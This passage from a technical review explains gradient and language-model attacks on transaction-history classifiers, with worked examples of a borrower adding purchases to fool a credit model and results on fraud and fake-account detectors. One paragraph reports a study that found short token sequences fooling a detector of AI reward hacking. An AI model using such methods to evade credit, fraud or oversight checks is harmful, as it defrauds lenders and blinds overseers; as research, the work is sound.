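| Cash machine | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Casino | (1.6, 0.3) | 1.33 | 1.14 |

With ε = 0.1, the nearest token is still grocery, so the projection undoes the step. The nearest token becomes cash machine at about ε = 0.18, is still cash machine at ε = 0.5, and becomes casino above ε = 1.75.

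In an image attack, ε sets how visible the change is. In a transaction sequence, it mostly affects which token the attack produces, and a new cash withdrawal or casino payment counts as one edit either way. The size of ε therefore doesn't determine how discreet or drastic the attack is.

Fursov and colleagues used ε = 1.0 and 30 steps. Anyone repeating the test should also record whether the projection comes after every step or only after the last, because this can decide whether an attack with the same ε and number of steps succeeds. In the example, 30 steps of 0.1 with a projection after each one never leave grocery, because each step is too short to change the token and the projection undoes it. If the steps accumulate and the signs of g stay the same, two steps are enough to reach cash machine and eighteen to reach casino.

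### HotFlip and the disagreement between rules

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attack text classifiers without taking a step at all. They use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the loss. For a swap from a token with embedding e to one with embedding e′, the estimate is

score = g · (e′ − e)

This first-order estimate assumes the loss keeps rising at the rate it has at e. Ebrahimi and colleagues write it in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others, but the result is the same for a model that looks up embeddings.

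For the borrower's placeholder, the two candidates score:

- Cash machine: 0.5 × 0.3 + (−0.3) × (−0.4) = 0.27
- Casino: 0.5 × 1.4 + (−0.3) × 0.2 = 0.64

HotFlip picks casino, while FGSM with ε = 0.5 picked cash machine. Some algebra shows why they differ. Finding the row nearest to e\* is the same as finding the row with the largest value of

sign(g) · (e′ − e) − ‖e′ − e‖² / (2ε)

The first term is close to the HotFlip score, except that it ignores the relative sizes of the coordinates of g. The second term penalises distance, and this penalty shrinks as ε grows. HotFlip has no such penalty because all swaps are the same length in one-hot space, so it doesn't penalise a code at the far edge of the embedding space more than a neighbour.

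Which token is nearest also depends on the distance measure. Some systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their length. The smallest step reached the point (0.3, 0.0), which is closest to casino by cosine similarity but still closest to grocery by Euclidean distance. Zaytsev and colleagues state that their gradient attacks used Euclidean distance, and other reports should be as specific.

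None of these rules runs the model on the record it proposes. Suppose the attacker now does that, with these invented results:

| Token | Rule that picks it | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | Default score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | Nearest row, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cash machine | Nearest row, ε = 0.5 | +0.27 | +0.19 | 0.33 |
| Casino | HotFlip score; nearest row, ε = 2; cosine similarity, ε = 0.1 | +0.64 | −0.22 | 0.50 |

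The cash withdrawal gets the borrower the loan. The casino payment has by far the best estimate but makes the score worse. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at grocery, and casino is nearly three times as far from there as cash machine is, so the slope can change more along the way. An attack should therefore use the gradient to choose a shortlist, run the model with each token on it, and keep the one that does best. In a transfer attack, the substitute model has to do this scoring, and the target may still respond differently.

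The estimates are useful because they take little compute. An average history in Fursov and colleagues' credit-default data has 268 records drawn from a vocabulary of 400 codes, so there are about 107,000 possible single replacements. Scoring them exactly takes about 107,000 runs of the model, whereas HotFlip estimates them all with one forward and one backward pass. HotFlip also uses the estimates to choose both the position and the token, whereas the 2021 attack chose the position at random.

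Fursov and colleagues (2020) ran HotFlip on bank transactions as a baseline. The target model predicted a customer's gender from three days of payments, about ten records. HotFlip changed roughly a tenth of each sequence and lowered the target's accuracy by 26 percentage points, even though it used gradients from a different model. On news headlines, it often inserted the same strong word repeatedly. This would be expected because HotFlip's score does not penalise distance, so a token whose embedding lies far out in a useful direction can score highest at many positions. The equivalent in bank data would be a run of identical unusual purchases, which is easy to notice.

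### Adding records at the end

A borrower can't replace last month's payments, so the append version matters more for credit. In Concat FGSM, Fursov and colleagues add k random records to the end of the history and run FGSM on those records only, so the edit count is exactly k. They set k to 4 in most experiments and to 6 for credit default.

Inserting the placeholder before computing the gradient also means that the score already includes most of the side effects of adding a record. In HotFlip, inserting a character into a word moves every later character one place to the right, and the estimate needs a term for each move. A record added at the end of a sequence has none after it to move, but it can still push earlier records out of the input or change their timing, as in TransactionGPT and PRAGMA.

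Adding a placeholder may itself change the decision. A test should therefore compare the final score with that of the original history, and report the effect of random additions. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the gradient an effect that any extra purchase would have had.

An attack can add several records sequentially or simultaneously. The sequential version adds one record and optimises it before adding the next. The simultaneous version adds all the records at once as mask tokens, which stand for unknown records, and then replaces them together.

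The sequential and simultaneous versions can fail in opposite ways. Suppose a drug store payment raises the loss by 0.10 and a bookshop payment raises it by 0.08, but the two together raise it by only 0.05. The sequential version adds the drug store, finds that adding the bookshop would reduce the loss, and tries another record. The simultaneous version may add both, because it chose each one while the other was still a placeholder. Now suppose a hotel and an airline each lower the loss slightly on their own but raise it by 0.30 as a pair. The sequential version will probably never find this pair, because it would first have to add a record that lowers the loss. The simultaneous version could find it, especially if it repeats its steps and updates each record as the other changes.

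Fursov and colleagues report only one result per dataset for Concat FGSM in their main results, so these don't show whether adding records one at a time works better than adding them all at once. They did compare the two for a related attack that draws its candidates from a transaction language model. On one of the age-group datasets, adding two records one after the other left an adversarial accuracy of 0.12, against 0.25 for adding both at once. Adding them one at a time also did better on the other age-group dataset and on churn, by smaller margins. This is some evidence for adding records one at a time, at least when the attack adds only two.

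### Choosing the amount and the time

A valid transaction needs an amount as well as a merchant code, but in the 2021 attack the gradient chooses only the code. The amount is drawn at random from the bins, subject to an overall limit. Fursov and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by appending one record to histories in an age-group dataset and varying the limit from 300 to 100,000 in the dataset's currency. They conclude that the amount makes no difference, but adversarial accuracy was 0.09 to 0.20 for limits up to 1,000 and 0.01 to 0.05 for limits of 3,000 or more. Larger amounts may have helped somewhat, but the attack mostly worked even under the tightest limits, so its success depended mostly on the code. This may not hold for credit default, where the size of a payment is obviously related to the ability to repay.

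If an attack does optimise the amount, it has to keep the fields of a record consistent. When a model joins the embeddings of the fields end to end, the first-order estimate for a whole record is just a sum:

score = g_code · (change in code embedding) + g_amount · (change in amount embedding) + g_time · (change in time embedding)

The best record by this formula combines the best code and the best amount, chosen separately, so it could be a casino payment of 0.40 or a 9,000 purchase at a bakery. The attack must therefore check that the code and amount are plausible together while it is choosing them.

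In the 2020 paper, Fursov and colleagues combine the merchant code, the transaction type and one of ten amount bins into a single token, such as 4814_1030_3. If the vocabulary contains only combinations that occur in real data, projection always produces one of those combinations. The drawback is a larger vocabulary with fewer training examples of each token. Zaytsev and colleagues kept the fields separate in their competition, but required each amount to lie between the smallest and largest seen for its merchant code, and narrowed that range by 5% to avoid disputes about the edges. This excludes the 9,000 bakery purchase unless the data contain a bakery purchase at least that large. A single outlier can therefore widen the range, and limits at, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles would be a stricter test.

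If a model treats amounts as continuous, as TransactionGPT does, an attacker can change the amount gradually, like a pixel value, and only has to round it to the nearest cent. The merchant code is categorical, so the attacker still has to swap it for another code.

An appended record must be dated after the last real one and no later than the borrower's application. This usually leaves the attacker only a few possible dates, so the simplest approach is to try each one.

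### Greedy search as a yardstick

With so few codes, an attacker can often do without gradients. Greedy brute-force search tries every candidate for one change, keeps the best, and repeats this for the next change. Fursov and colleagues use it as a baseline and consider it close to the best possible attack in their black-box setting. They found their other attacks comparable in quality.

The number of model runs needed depends on what the attacker may change. With 400 codes and a fixed amount, trying every code for one appended record takes 400 runs, and appending four records greedily takes 1,600. Trying every combination of four codes would take 25.6 billion. For two records, the full search takes 160,000 runs, which is manageable for a small recurrent network that scores histories in large batches. A tester can use it to find the best pair for a sample of customers and measure how far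 the greedy and gradient attacks fall short.

Greedy search is a good benchmark only if it tries every possible change at each step. Zaytsev and colleagues compared a greedy search with a gradient attack on the same credit-default model, a GRU. Both methods had full access to the model and could change up to about ten of a customer's 300 records. At each step, the search drew 1,000 candidate changes and kept the best.

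| Attack on the GRU | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Ten random changes | 0.701 |
| Search over 1,000 candidates per step | 0.396 |
| FGSM with nearest-token projection | 0.334 |

The random changes had almost no effect, so the damage came from choosing the records well. Both attacks pushed the ROC AUC below 0.5, so the network usually ranked a defaulter as safer than a customer who repaid. The gradient attack did better than the search, so the search must have missed the best changes. This is probably because 1,000 candidates are a tiny sample of the possible single changes, of which there are up to 30 million with 300 positions, about 1,000 merchant codes and 100 amount bins. Zaytsev and colleagues also found that drawing more candidates per step made the attack stronger.

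Even an exhaustive greedy search can miss combinations like the hotel and the airline. Beam search misses fewer of them because it carries several partial solutions forward instead of one. The best attack in the competition drew 10,000 candidates at each step and kept the top 100. Ebrahimi and colleagues found beam search more effective than greedy search on news articles, particularly when they required the classifier to give its wrong answer with high confidence. With HotFlip estimates, a beam of width b and a budget of r changes needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

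### When projection loses the attack

FGSM takes a step and projects. Another approach optimises the embeddings freely for many steps, until the model gives the output the attacker wants, and projects only at the end. This attack often works very well before the projection but fails after it.

The theory is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, attack language models that read financial text, not transaction histories. They replace each token with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary that add up to 1, so that a position can hold, for example, 60% of one word and 40% of another. Their attacker wants the loss to be as low as possible, and they prove that

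L\*_C ≤ L\*_D

where L\*_C is the lowest loss over all such mixtures and L\*_D is the lowest loss over real tokens. A real token is a mixture with all its weight in one place, so the continuous search includes every real option and many others besides. It can't do worse.

But the continuous solution may score much better than any real token, and the bound is then of little use to the attacker. Suppose a mixture of 60% grocery and 40% casino in the borrower's placeholder would lower the default score to 0.10. Choosing the token with the largest weight gives grocery, and the score goes back to 0.40. The best real option is the cash machine, at 0.33, which has no weight in the mixture. The bound holds, since 0.10 is less than 0.33, but the continuous solution led to the wrong token.

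A test that attacks embeddings without projecting the result back to real tokens will therefore tend to overstate how vulnerable the model is. A failed attack also proves little, because gradient descent may miss the best mixture of tokens. If a search covered the whole space between the tokens and found no mixture that changed the decision, no real token could change it either. Some verification methods show only that a model withstands every shift of up to 0.002, which does not establish that it withstands swapping one merchant code for another.

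In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (June 2026), Belenky, Itria and Johns ran into the problem with another kind of input, records of what AI agents did. They had built a detector for reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward by exploiting the check on its work instead of doing the task. A small transformer reads the record, and a linear probe (a simple classifier on the transformer's output) gives the probability of a hack. The researchers then looked for short token sequences that would push this probability as high or as low as possible.

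Gradient descent on the input vectors shifted the detector's probability as intended in continuous space, but the effect disappeared after projection to the nearest tokens, and the text was close to gibberish. Searching among real tokens worked. For each position, the search used the gradient to shortlist candidates, scored each with the actual detector and kept the best, then made three more passes over the whole sequence. This brought the probability as close to 0 or 1 as desired. In one sequence, a single swap raised it from 0.003 to 0.877.

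The gradient guided both attempts, so the failure was in the projection. However, Belenky and colleagues were generating sequences from scratch, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Changing one record in a real payment history means rounding far fewer embeddings to tokens, so the loss from projection may well be smaller.

Rounding many tokens at once is especially harmful to an attack. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) compares two versions of an attack on text classifiers that differ only in how they round. One optimises all positions and then rounds them together. On a small sample of film reviews, it reached the lowest loss of any method compared, but lost that advantage as soon as it rounded. The other version rounds one position, re-optimises the remaining ones to compensate, and repeats until every position holds a real token. On news articles, the classifier's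 accuracy fell from 99.6% to 43.7% when the attack rounded all positions together, and to 2.7% when it rounded step by step. The step-by-step version needed about five times as many queries to the model.

Their attack rounds the most uncertain position first, while the others can still change. The same approach would suit the simultaneous version of Concat FGSM, which otherwise has to fix all its new records at once. No one seems to have tried it on transactions.

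Liu and colleagues handle rounding by forcing the weights at each position to concentrate on fewer and fewer tokens during optimisation. Against FinBERT, a language model for financial text, the full attack succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when they just took the largest weight at the end. Projection therefore doesn't always destroy an attack, and here the attack lost about a fifth of its successes. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, a 2025 paper on language models, projection typically returned the loss to its starting value.

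Another option is to sample instead of taking the nearest token. Heijmans and colleagues do this in their attack on money-laundering detection in payment networks. For every payment, the attack learns the probability of redirecting it and a probability for each possible new recipient. After each update, it adjusts the redirection probabilities so that the expected number of redirected payments stays within the budget. At the end, it samples several complete networks, runs the real model on each, and keeps the one on which the model does worst. For a customer's history, the equivalent is to learn a probability for each merchant code at each new position, draw perhaps a hundred complete sets of records, and score them all. In the borrower's case, a draw from the 60/40 mixture could never produce the cash machine, so sampling helps only if the optimisation leaves some weight on the good tokens.

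*MEMSAD* (2026), a paper about attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, shows that finding the best tokens in its version of the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. It attributes the difficulty to the requirement that the answer consist of whole tokens, since the continuous version is tractable within any region where the network's units keep the same on-off pattern. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a tester can still solve small cases exactly by trying every option, such as when a borrower adds one or two purchases from a list of 400 codes. Gradients and projection become necessary when the attack may replace old records, choose amounts freely or add more than two or three purchases.

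## Using a language model to propose plausible transactions

The embedding gradient in the last section ranked a casino payment as the borrower's best purchase, although nothing in the history suggests gambling. Several attacks avoid such implausible choices by taking candidate records from a language model. In the main studies, this is a small model trained only on payment histories. It proposes records that are likely in context, and the attack chooses among them using a classifier's score.

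*Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) uses a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per token, far smaller than any chat model. During training, about half the tokens in each transaction history are hidden and another tenth are swapped for random ones, and the model learns to restore the originals. This requires transaction histories but no labels. The researchers trained on all the data they had. An outsider with less data would end up with a less accurate model of the bank's normal transactions.

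### Sampling Fool

The simplest of these attacks is Sampling Fool. In the version that Fursov and colleagues tested in 2021, it works as follows:

1. Choose some records at random and replace their tokens with a mask.
2. Run the language model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each masked position.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities and draw a token for each position.
4. Repeat the draw until there are 100 altered histories.
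5. Run the substitute model on all of them and keep the one that does the most damage to its prediction.

The attack doesn't use gradients, so it also works on models without gradients, such as boosted trees. An appendix to the paper gives 200 draws instead of 100. The difference probably matters little, because the attack stopped improving at about 100.

Step 3 has a setting called the temperature, τ. If the language model gives token j the score s_j, the probability of drawing it is

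q_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

A temperature near 0 almost always produces the top-scoring token, and a very high one makes all tokens nearly equally likely. Suppose we add one masked record to the end of the invented borrower's history, and the vocabulary has only four codes. The last column gives the default score that would result from each purchase.

| Code | Language model's score | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | Default score |
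|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | 4 | 88.1% | 71.8% | 54.8% | 0.40 |
| Restaurant | 3 | 11.9% | 26.4% | 33.3% | 0.39 |
| Cash machine | 0 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 0.33 |
| Casino | −1 | Under 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.50 |

Only the cash withdrawal takes the borrower below the bank's threshold of 0.35. The chance that ten draws include it is 0.3% at a temperature of τ = 0.5, 12% at τ = 1 and 54% at τ = 2. The higher temperature also produces more casino transactions, but the classifier's score filters them out.

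Fursov and colleagues set the temperature τ to 2. They report that high temperatures make the attack more varied but less effective, the opposite of what happens in this example. This is probably because a real vocabulary has hundreds of codes, so a flatter distribution spreads the draws over many purchases that don't help the attack.

The language model contributes plausibility more than speed, at least for very short additions. In the example, trying all four codes would take four runs of the classifier and would certainly find the cash machine. Even with 400 codes, an exhaustive search for one new record needs only two to four times as many runs as Sampling Fool.

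### Appending sampled records

The append version, Concat Sampling Fool, adds k masked records to the end of the history and fills them all by sampling from the language model's probabilities. The sequential version adds one record at a time, and at each step keeps the candidate that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

Filling several masks at once can produce odd combinations. After an airline ticket, for example, the language model may give "hotel" a high probability at both of the next two positions. Each draw is plausible alone, but together they may show the customer paying for two hotels on the same night. The sequential version avoids this as long as the model's input includes the first new record when it proposes the second.

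The next table gives results from the 2021 study by Fursov and colleagues for transfer attacks in which both the target and the substitute were GRUs. Age 1 and Age 2 are the study's two age-group datasets. Each cell shows adversarial accuracy, most likely the share of predictions that stayed the same, with the mean number of edits in brackets.

| Dataset | Sampling Fool | Concat Sampling Fool | Concat FGSM |
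|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 0.45 (12.9) | 0.49 (2) | 0.47 (4) |
| Age 2 | 0.29 (5.2) | 0.25 (2) | 0.19 (4) |
| Churn | 0.69 (14.8) | 0.62 (2) | 0.46 (4) |
| Credit default | 0.78 (5.7) | 0.73 (6) | 0.44 (6) |

The fairest comparison between the two append attacks is on credit default, where both added six records. Records from the language model changed 27% of the predictions, and records chosen by gradient changed 56%. Restricting an attack to likely purchases seems to have halved its success rate there. On Age 2, however, the sequential version reduced adversarial accuracy to 0.12 with two sampled records, while Concat FGSM reduced it to 0.19 with four.

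The replacement version did surprisingly badly for an attack that can change past transactions. On the churn task, it changed almost 15 records but altered fewer predictions than appending two did. It picks positions at random and fills them with transactions that are likely under the language model, so many of its edits probably replace one ordinary purchase with another.

### Rejecting gradient choices that look unlikely

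LM FGSM takes the opposite route. It lets the gradient choose a token and uses a language model as a check. The check relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a sequence. For a history of n records to which the model gives probability P(x),

perplexity = P(x)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive records probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each record had been one of four equally likely codes. Lower perplexity means the history is more predictable to the model.

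LM FGSM takes the usual gradient step from the current embedding, then searches for the nearest token that keeps the perplexity of the history below a limit. In the borrower's case, a step of ε = 2 lands nearest to casino, with cash machine slightly further away. If the five existing records have a perplexity of 4 and the new record has the probabilities from the τ = 1 column above, appending the casino payment raises the perplexity to 7.7, and appending the cash withdrawal raises it to 6.5. A limit of 7 therefore rules out casino, and the attack uses cash machine instead.

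The check happens to help the attack here, since the casino payment would have raised the default score to 0.50. LM FGSM and plain FGSM had nearly the same adversarial accuracy on all four datasets (0.50 and 0.49 on Age 1, 0.20 and 0.21 on Age 2, 0.44 and 0.47 on churn, and 0.67 for both on credit default), so the limit did little to weaken the attack in practice. It may have blocked other changes that would have hurt the attack, or it may have been loose and rarely rejected anything. The published realism measures leave out LM FGSM, so they can't show whether either explanation is right.

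### How realistic the altered histories are

Fursov and colleagues measured realism by diversity rate, repetition rate and perplexity. The diversity rate is the number of different tokens an attack inserts, divided by the size of the vocabulary. The repetition rate is the share of inserted tokens that already occur in the customer's history. The results below are for Age 1 and include two random baselines, one that draws every code with equal probability and one that draws codes according to how often they occur.

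| Source of the new records | Perplexity | Repetition rate | Diversity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by frequency | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Sampling Fool | 4.28 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| FGSM | 4.71 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Concat Sampling Fool | 6.01 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Random, all codes equally likely | 7.49 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Concat FGSM | 17.76 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Concat FGSM is the least realistic attack. Its diversity rate of 0.08 means it used only about 15 of Age 1's 187 codes across all the customers it was run on. Nearly nine in ten of the transactions it added were with types of business the customer had never paid. Its perplexity was more than twice that of codes picked at random.

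Sampling Fool (4.28) and FGSM (4.71) have similar realism figures, but in the main experiment on the same data, Sampling Fool replaced about 13 records per customer and FGSM fewer than two. If the realism figures come from similar runs, Sampling Fool's individual replacements were far more predictable than FGSM's. The number of edits also affects the diversity rate, because an attack that inserts more records has more chances to use a new code.

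Low perplexity largely means that the new records are of common types. It does not show that a customer could have produced the history. The frequency baseline, for example, only draws common codes at random, yet it has the lowest perplexity in the table and a repetition rate of 0.99.

Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide one very strange record in a long history. Suppose a history has 86 records, the mean length in Age 1, and a perplexity of 4. Adding a purchase to which the language model gives a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity only to 4.26. A tester should therefore report the probability of each new record as well as the perplexity of the whole history.

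The language model's proposals reflect what is common among customers in general, and its input contains only codes and amounts. It can therefore propose transactions that look ordinary but are implausible for a particular customer, such as a second rent payment in the same week or a fuel purchase by someone with no car. The input does not include the account balance, the shop's opening hours or whether the customer was in another country that day. If a similar language model grades the proposed records, it will miss the same errors.

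Fursov and colleagues made some checks that don't depend on perplexity. Sampling Fool's tokens occurred about as often as in the original data, and its amounts had a realistic distribution. The researchers also looked through altered histories and judged them realistic. In a stronger test, fraud or credit analysts would try to tell altered histories from real ones. Plausible codes may not be enough to evade automatic checks, since a trained detector recognised nearly all the histories with sampled records at the end.

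### CASCADA: moving the whole history

CASCADA changes the transaction history as a whole, whereas the attacks described so far work record by record. It comes from the 2020 paper by Fursov and colleagues that also tested HotFlip on bank data. It uses a sequence-to-sequence model, in which an encoder compresses the history x into a hidden vector z and a decoder generates a history from z. The model is trained to restore histories in which tokens have been swapped, deleted, replaced or inserted.

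The attack starts at z₀, the vector for the original history, and uses gradient descent to find a vector z that minimises

C_s(z) + λ · D(z, z₀)

Here C_s is a substitute classifier's score for the class under attack, and D estimates the share of the history that has changed. A larger λ keeps the result closer to the original. D is a neural network, trained on about two million pairs of histories, because the real edit count changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient.

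The decoder then turns every vector along the path into a history. This step replaces the projection step of FGSM because the decoder outputs only real tokens for any vector. The attack keeps the history with the fewest edits among those that change the predicted class. If none of them change it, the attack keeps the one with the lowest score.

The learned distance estimator and the decoder both introduce errors. The estimator was off by 0.15 on average, or about one and a half records in a history of ten. The printed distance formula gives 1 for two identical histories when it should give 0, so anyone rebuilding the attack should check the sign in the released code. The decoder doesn't always reproduce its input exactly, so some edits may appear even if the vector hasn't changed.

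The paper compares CASCADA with HotFlip and two kinds of random search in the hidden space. The random walk tries random points around z₀. The Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) walk takes random steps too, but accepts each one with a probability that depends on the result:

α = exp(−w/σ_w − u/σ_c)

In this formula, w is the amount of editing, u is 1 if the predicted class is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and the two σ values set how much each counts. The walk therefore tends to stay in places where a few edits change the prediction.

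The bank data were the short histories used for gender prediction in the earlier HotFlip result. The target model was a logistic regression on weighted token counts, which ignores the order of the records.

| Attack | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of history changed | Logarithm of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 26 | 0.10 | 5.15 |
| CASCADA | 32 | 0.20 | 4.49 |
| Random walk | 40 | 0.56 | 4.29 |
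| MCMC walk | 55 | 0.72 | 4.28 |

The more of the history an attack changed, the more accuracy fell. The MCMC walk did the most damage, but it replaced most of the customer's records, so the resulting history may no longer describe the same person. CASCADA changed twice as much as HotFlip and lowered accuracy by six more points. Its main advantage is that its sequences are more predictable, with a perplexity of about 89, compared with 172 for HotFlip, after converting from logarithms. These perplexities aren't comparable with the Age 1 figures, which come from a different language model and vocabulary.

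These experiments don't test what a borrower could do. The sequence-to-sequence model accepts a list of permitted operations, and Fursov and colleagues suggest allowing only additions for bank data. But they tested that restriction on news headlines, where the attack lowered accuracy by 62 points, as it did without the restriction, but had to change half of the text instead of 39%. The attack could also insert additions anywhere in the sequence, while a borrower can only add new purchases at the end.

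### DILMA: retraining the language model for each customer

DILMA (Differentiable Language Model Attack) appears in the same paper as the four-layer transformer. It adjusts the language model until the model proposes damaging tokens, whereas Sampling Fool leaves its language model unchanged and relies on chance to draw damaging tokens.

Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so gradients cannot pass through it. Fursov and colleagues get around this with a known method, the straight-through Gumbel estimator. On the forward pass, the program adds random noise to the language model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total, which amounts to a random draw. On the backward pass, it computes the gradient as if it had used a smooth mixture of tokens. This gradient is approximate, but the program can use it to adjust the language model.

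For each history x, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Pass x through the language model to get scores for every position.
2. Draw an altered history x′ from those scores.
3. Run a substitute classifier on x′ and estimate the edit count with another neural network.
4. Compute the loss and update the language model. Changing only its last layers worked better than changing all of them.
5. Save a new altered history, made up either of the most likely token at each position or of tokens drawn at random.

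At the end, the attack chooses among the saved histories by much the same rule as CASCADA. The language model returns to its original state before the next customer. The loss is

L = β(1 − D(x′, x))² − ln(1 − C_y(x′))

where D is the estimated edit count, C_y is the substitute's probability for the true class and β sets the importance of the edit count. The first term is smallest when there is exactly one edit, so it discourages both heavy rewriting and leaving the history alone.

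For the invented borrower, the class under attack is default, and its score starts at 0.40. With β = 1, the unchanged history has a loss of 1 + 0.51 = 1.51. A single edit that lowers the score to 0.33 has a loss of 0.40, while three edits that lower it to 0.10 have a loss of 4 + 0.11 = 4.11. The loss is therefore much lower for the single edit, even though the three edits reduce the score further.

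The paper tests the attack on two sets of bank transactions, with a convolutional network as the substitute and a GRU as the target. The substitute was trained on half of the target's training data, which should make transfer easier than it would be for an outside attacker without that data. The table gives the normalised accuracy drop, which reaches 1 only if a single edit changes every prediction.

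| Attack | Age group | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| HotFlip | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Sampling Fool | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| DILMA, most likely tokens | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| DILMA, random draws | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Retraining the language model did not reliably improve the attack. DILMA with random draws beat Sampling Fool on gender but lost to it on age, and DILMA without random draws lost on both. Fursov and colleagues attribute the age result to a weak target model, which put only 46% of customers in the correct one of four groups. The stronger argument for DILMA is that it still works against defended models. After the researchers retrained the gender model on attacked histories, HotFlip's figure fell from 0.97 to 0.10, while DILMA's fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Sampling Fool's figure was just as stable, at 0.71, and it needed no tuning.

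Both 2020 papers also include medical insurance claims, where the task is to detect fraud. Each history is a series of visits with a drug code and an amount for each, so it is similar in form to a payment history. The language-model attacks did poorly on these claims. CASCADA lowered accuracy by 26 points and HotFlip by 92. In the DILMA paper, the normalised accuracy drop was 0.01 for Sampling Fool, 0.06 for DILMA with random draws and 0.21 for HotFlip. Only 1.5% of the histories were fraudulent, so changing most predictions means making an honest history look like fraud, and records that the language model rates as likely are badly suited to that. The results provide little evidence about the reverse case, in which a fraudster wants to look honest and ordinary records might well help.

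*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on text, uses no substitute model. It uses reinforcement learning to train a masked language model's output layer directly on the target's scores.

### Adding a generated post to an account's history

More recent tests of this kind of attack involve models that websites use to detect malicious accounts. Such a model reads an account's posts in order and labels the whole account, just as a bank's model scores a whole customer. The account holder can add posts but may not be able to edit old ones. The histories contain text, so the results apply only partly to transactions.

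*PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) presents a text generator that writes one new post for the end of an account's history. The generator reads the earlier posts and gives more weight to those on the new post's topic. Its training combines four losses. One rewards posts that change the classifier's decision, and the others keep the post close to the user's style, the chosen topic and the user's three latest posts.

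The experiments covered 3,940 Yelp reviewers, about half of them fraudulent, and 794 Wikipedia editors, half of them vandals. One target was the sequence-processing part of TIES, Facebook's fake-account model. When PETGEN had full access to TIES, a single generated post per account changed 35.8% of the previously correct decisions on Yelp. The figure was 19.7% when PETGEN learned from a substitute model instead. Both figures include honest accounts that the model then labelled as malicious, a change that would not help a fraudster.

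Appending a copy of one of the user's own earlier posts on a similar topic changed about 12% of decisions in both settings. This control suggests that a good part of the effect comes from making the history longer rather than from the content of the new post. The equivalent in a transaction test would be to repeat one of the customer's earlier purchases.

As with Sampling Fool, greater realism made the attack less effective. A version of PETGEN that added only the attack loss to the basic generator changed 45.3% of decisions on Yelp, about ten points more than the full system. He and colleagues also asked two people to compare PETGEN's posts with those of an older generator, Malcom. They rated 40% of the pairs as equally realistic and chose PETGEN in 58% of the rest. The comparison did not include real posts, so it doesn't show that PETGEN's posts would pass as human-written.

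*ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) repeated the attack on the same two datasets and added posts generated by LLaMA, a general language model. The table gives F1 scores for detecting malicious accounts.

| Dataset and detector | No attack | PETGEN post added | LLaMA post added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, recurrent network | 0.658 | 0.605 | 0.628 |
| Wikipedia, TIES | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.581 |
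| Wikipedia, ROBAD | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.697 |
| Yelp, recurrent network | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| Yelp, TIES | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Yelp, ROBAD | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.682 |

LLaMA did about as well as PETGEN, which was trained specifically for this attack. On Yelp, LLaMA's posts lowered the F1 score slightly more than PETGEN's for every detector in the table. A general model may therefore be enough to produce a damaging post. However, the comparison lacks a control such as the copied post, so part of the drop may again come from adding any post at all.

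The effect was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. In 2021, a PETGEN post made with a substitute model lowered TIES's F1 score on Yelp from 0.686 to 0.554. In 2025, the score fell only from 0.683 to 0.661, on a dataset with the same numbers of users and posts. Some difference in the set-up must explain the gap, and a tester should not treat either figure as typical.

ROBAD is a detector designed to withstand these attacks. One transformer turns each post into a vector, and another processes the vectors in order. The detector is trained on each history both with and without an attacker's post, under the same correct label. An extra loss makes the representations of the two versions more similar and those of different accounts less similar. On Wikipedia, adding a LLaMA post lowered the F1 score from 0.690 to 0.619 without this training, but left it almost unchanged with it.

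These histories are short, with a median of nine posts on Yelp and 15 on Wikipedia, so one post can make up a large part of a history. Posts are also free and can contain any words, whereas a purchase costs money and the bank's model receives little more than its code, amount and date.

### General chat models

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that used a general chat model to propose changes to a customer's tokenised transaction history. Recent attacks on card-fraud classifiers that take tabular data use other methods. *FRAUD-RLA* uses reinforcement learning, and *Foe for Fraud* (2025) applies FGSM to a logistic regression and then tries the altered transactions on a random forest.

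The nearest test involves money laundering. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, used a large language model to edit groups of laundering transactions in AMLWorld, a synthetic network of accounts. The model could insert intermediary accounts, merge or split accounts, and adjust amounts and times. In one version it worked without feedback. In another, the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

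R = validity + λ · (S_before − S_after)

where the validity term penalises edits that the program can't carry out, and S is a detector's performance before and after the edit. The table gives average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks laundering above ordinary payments.

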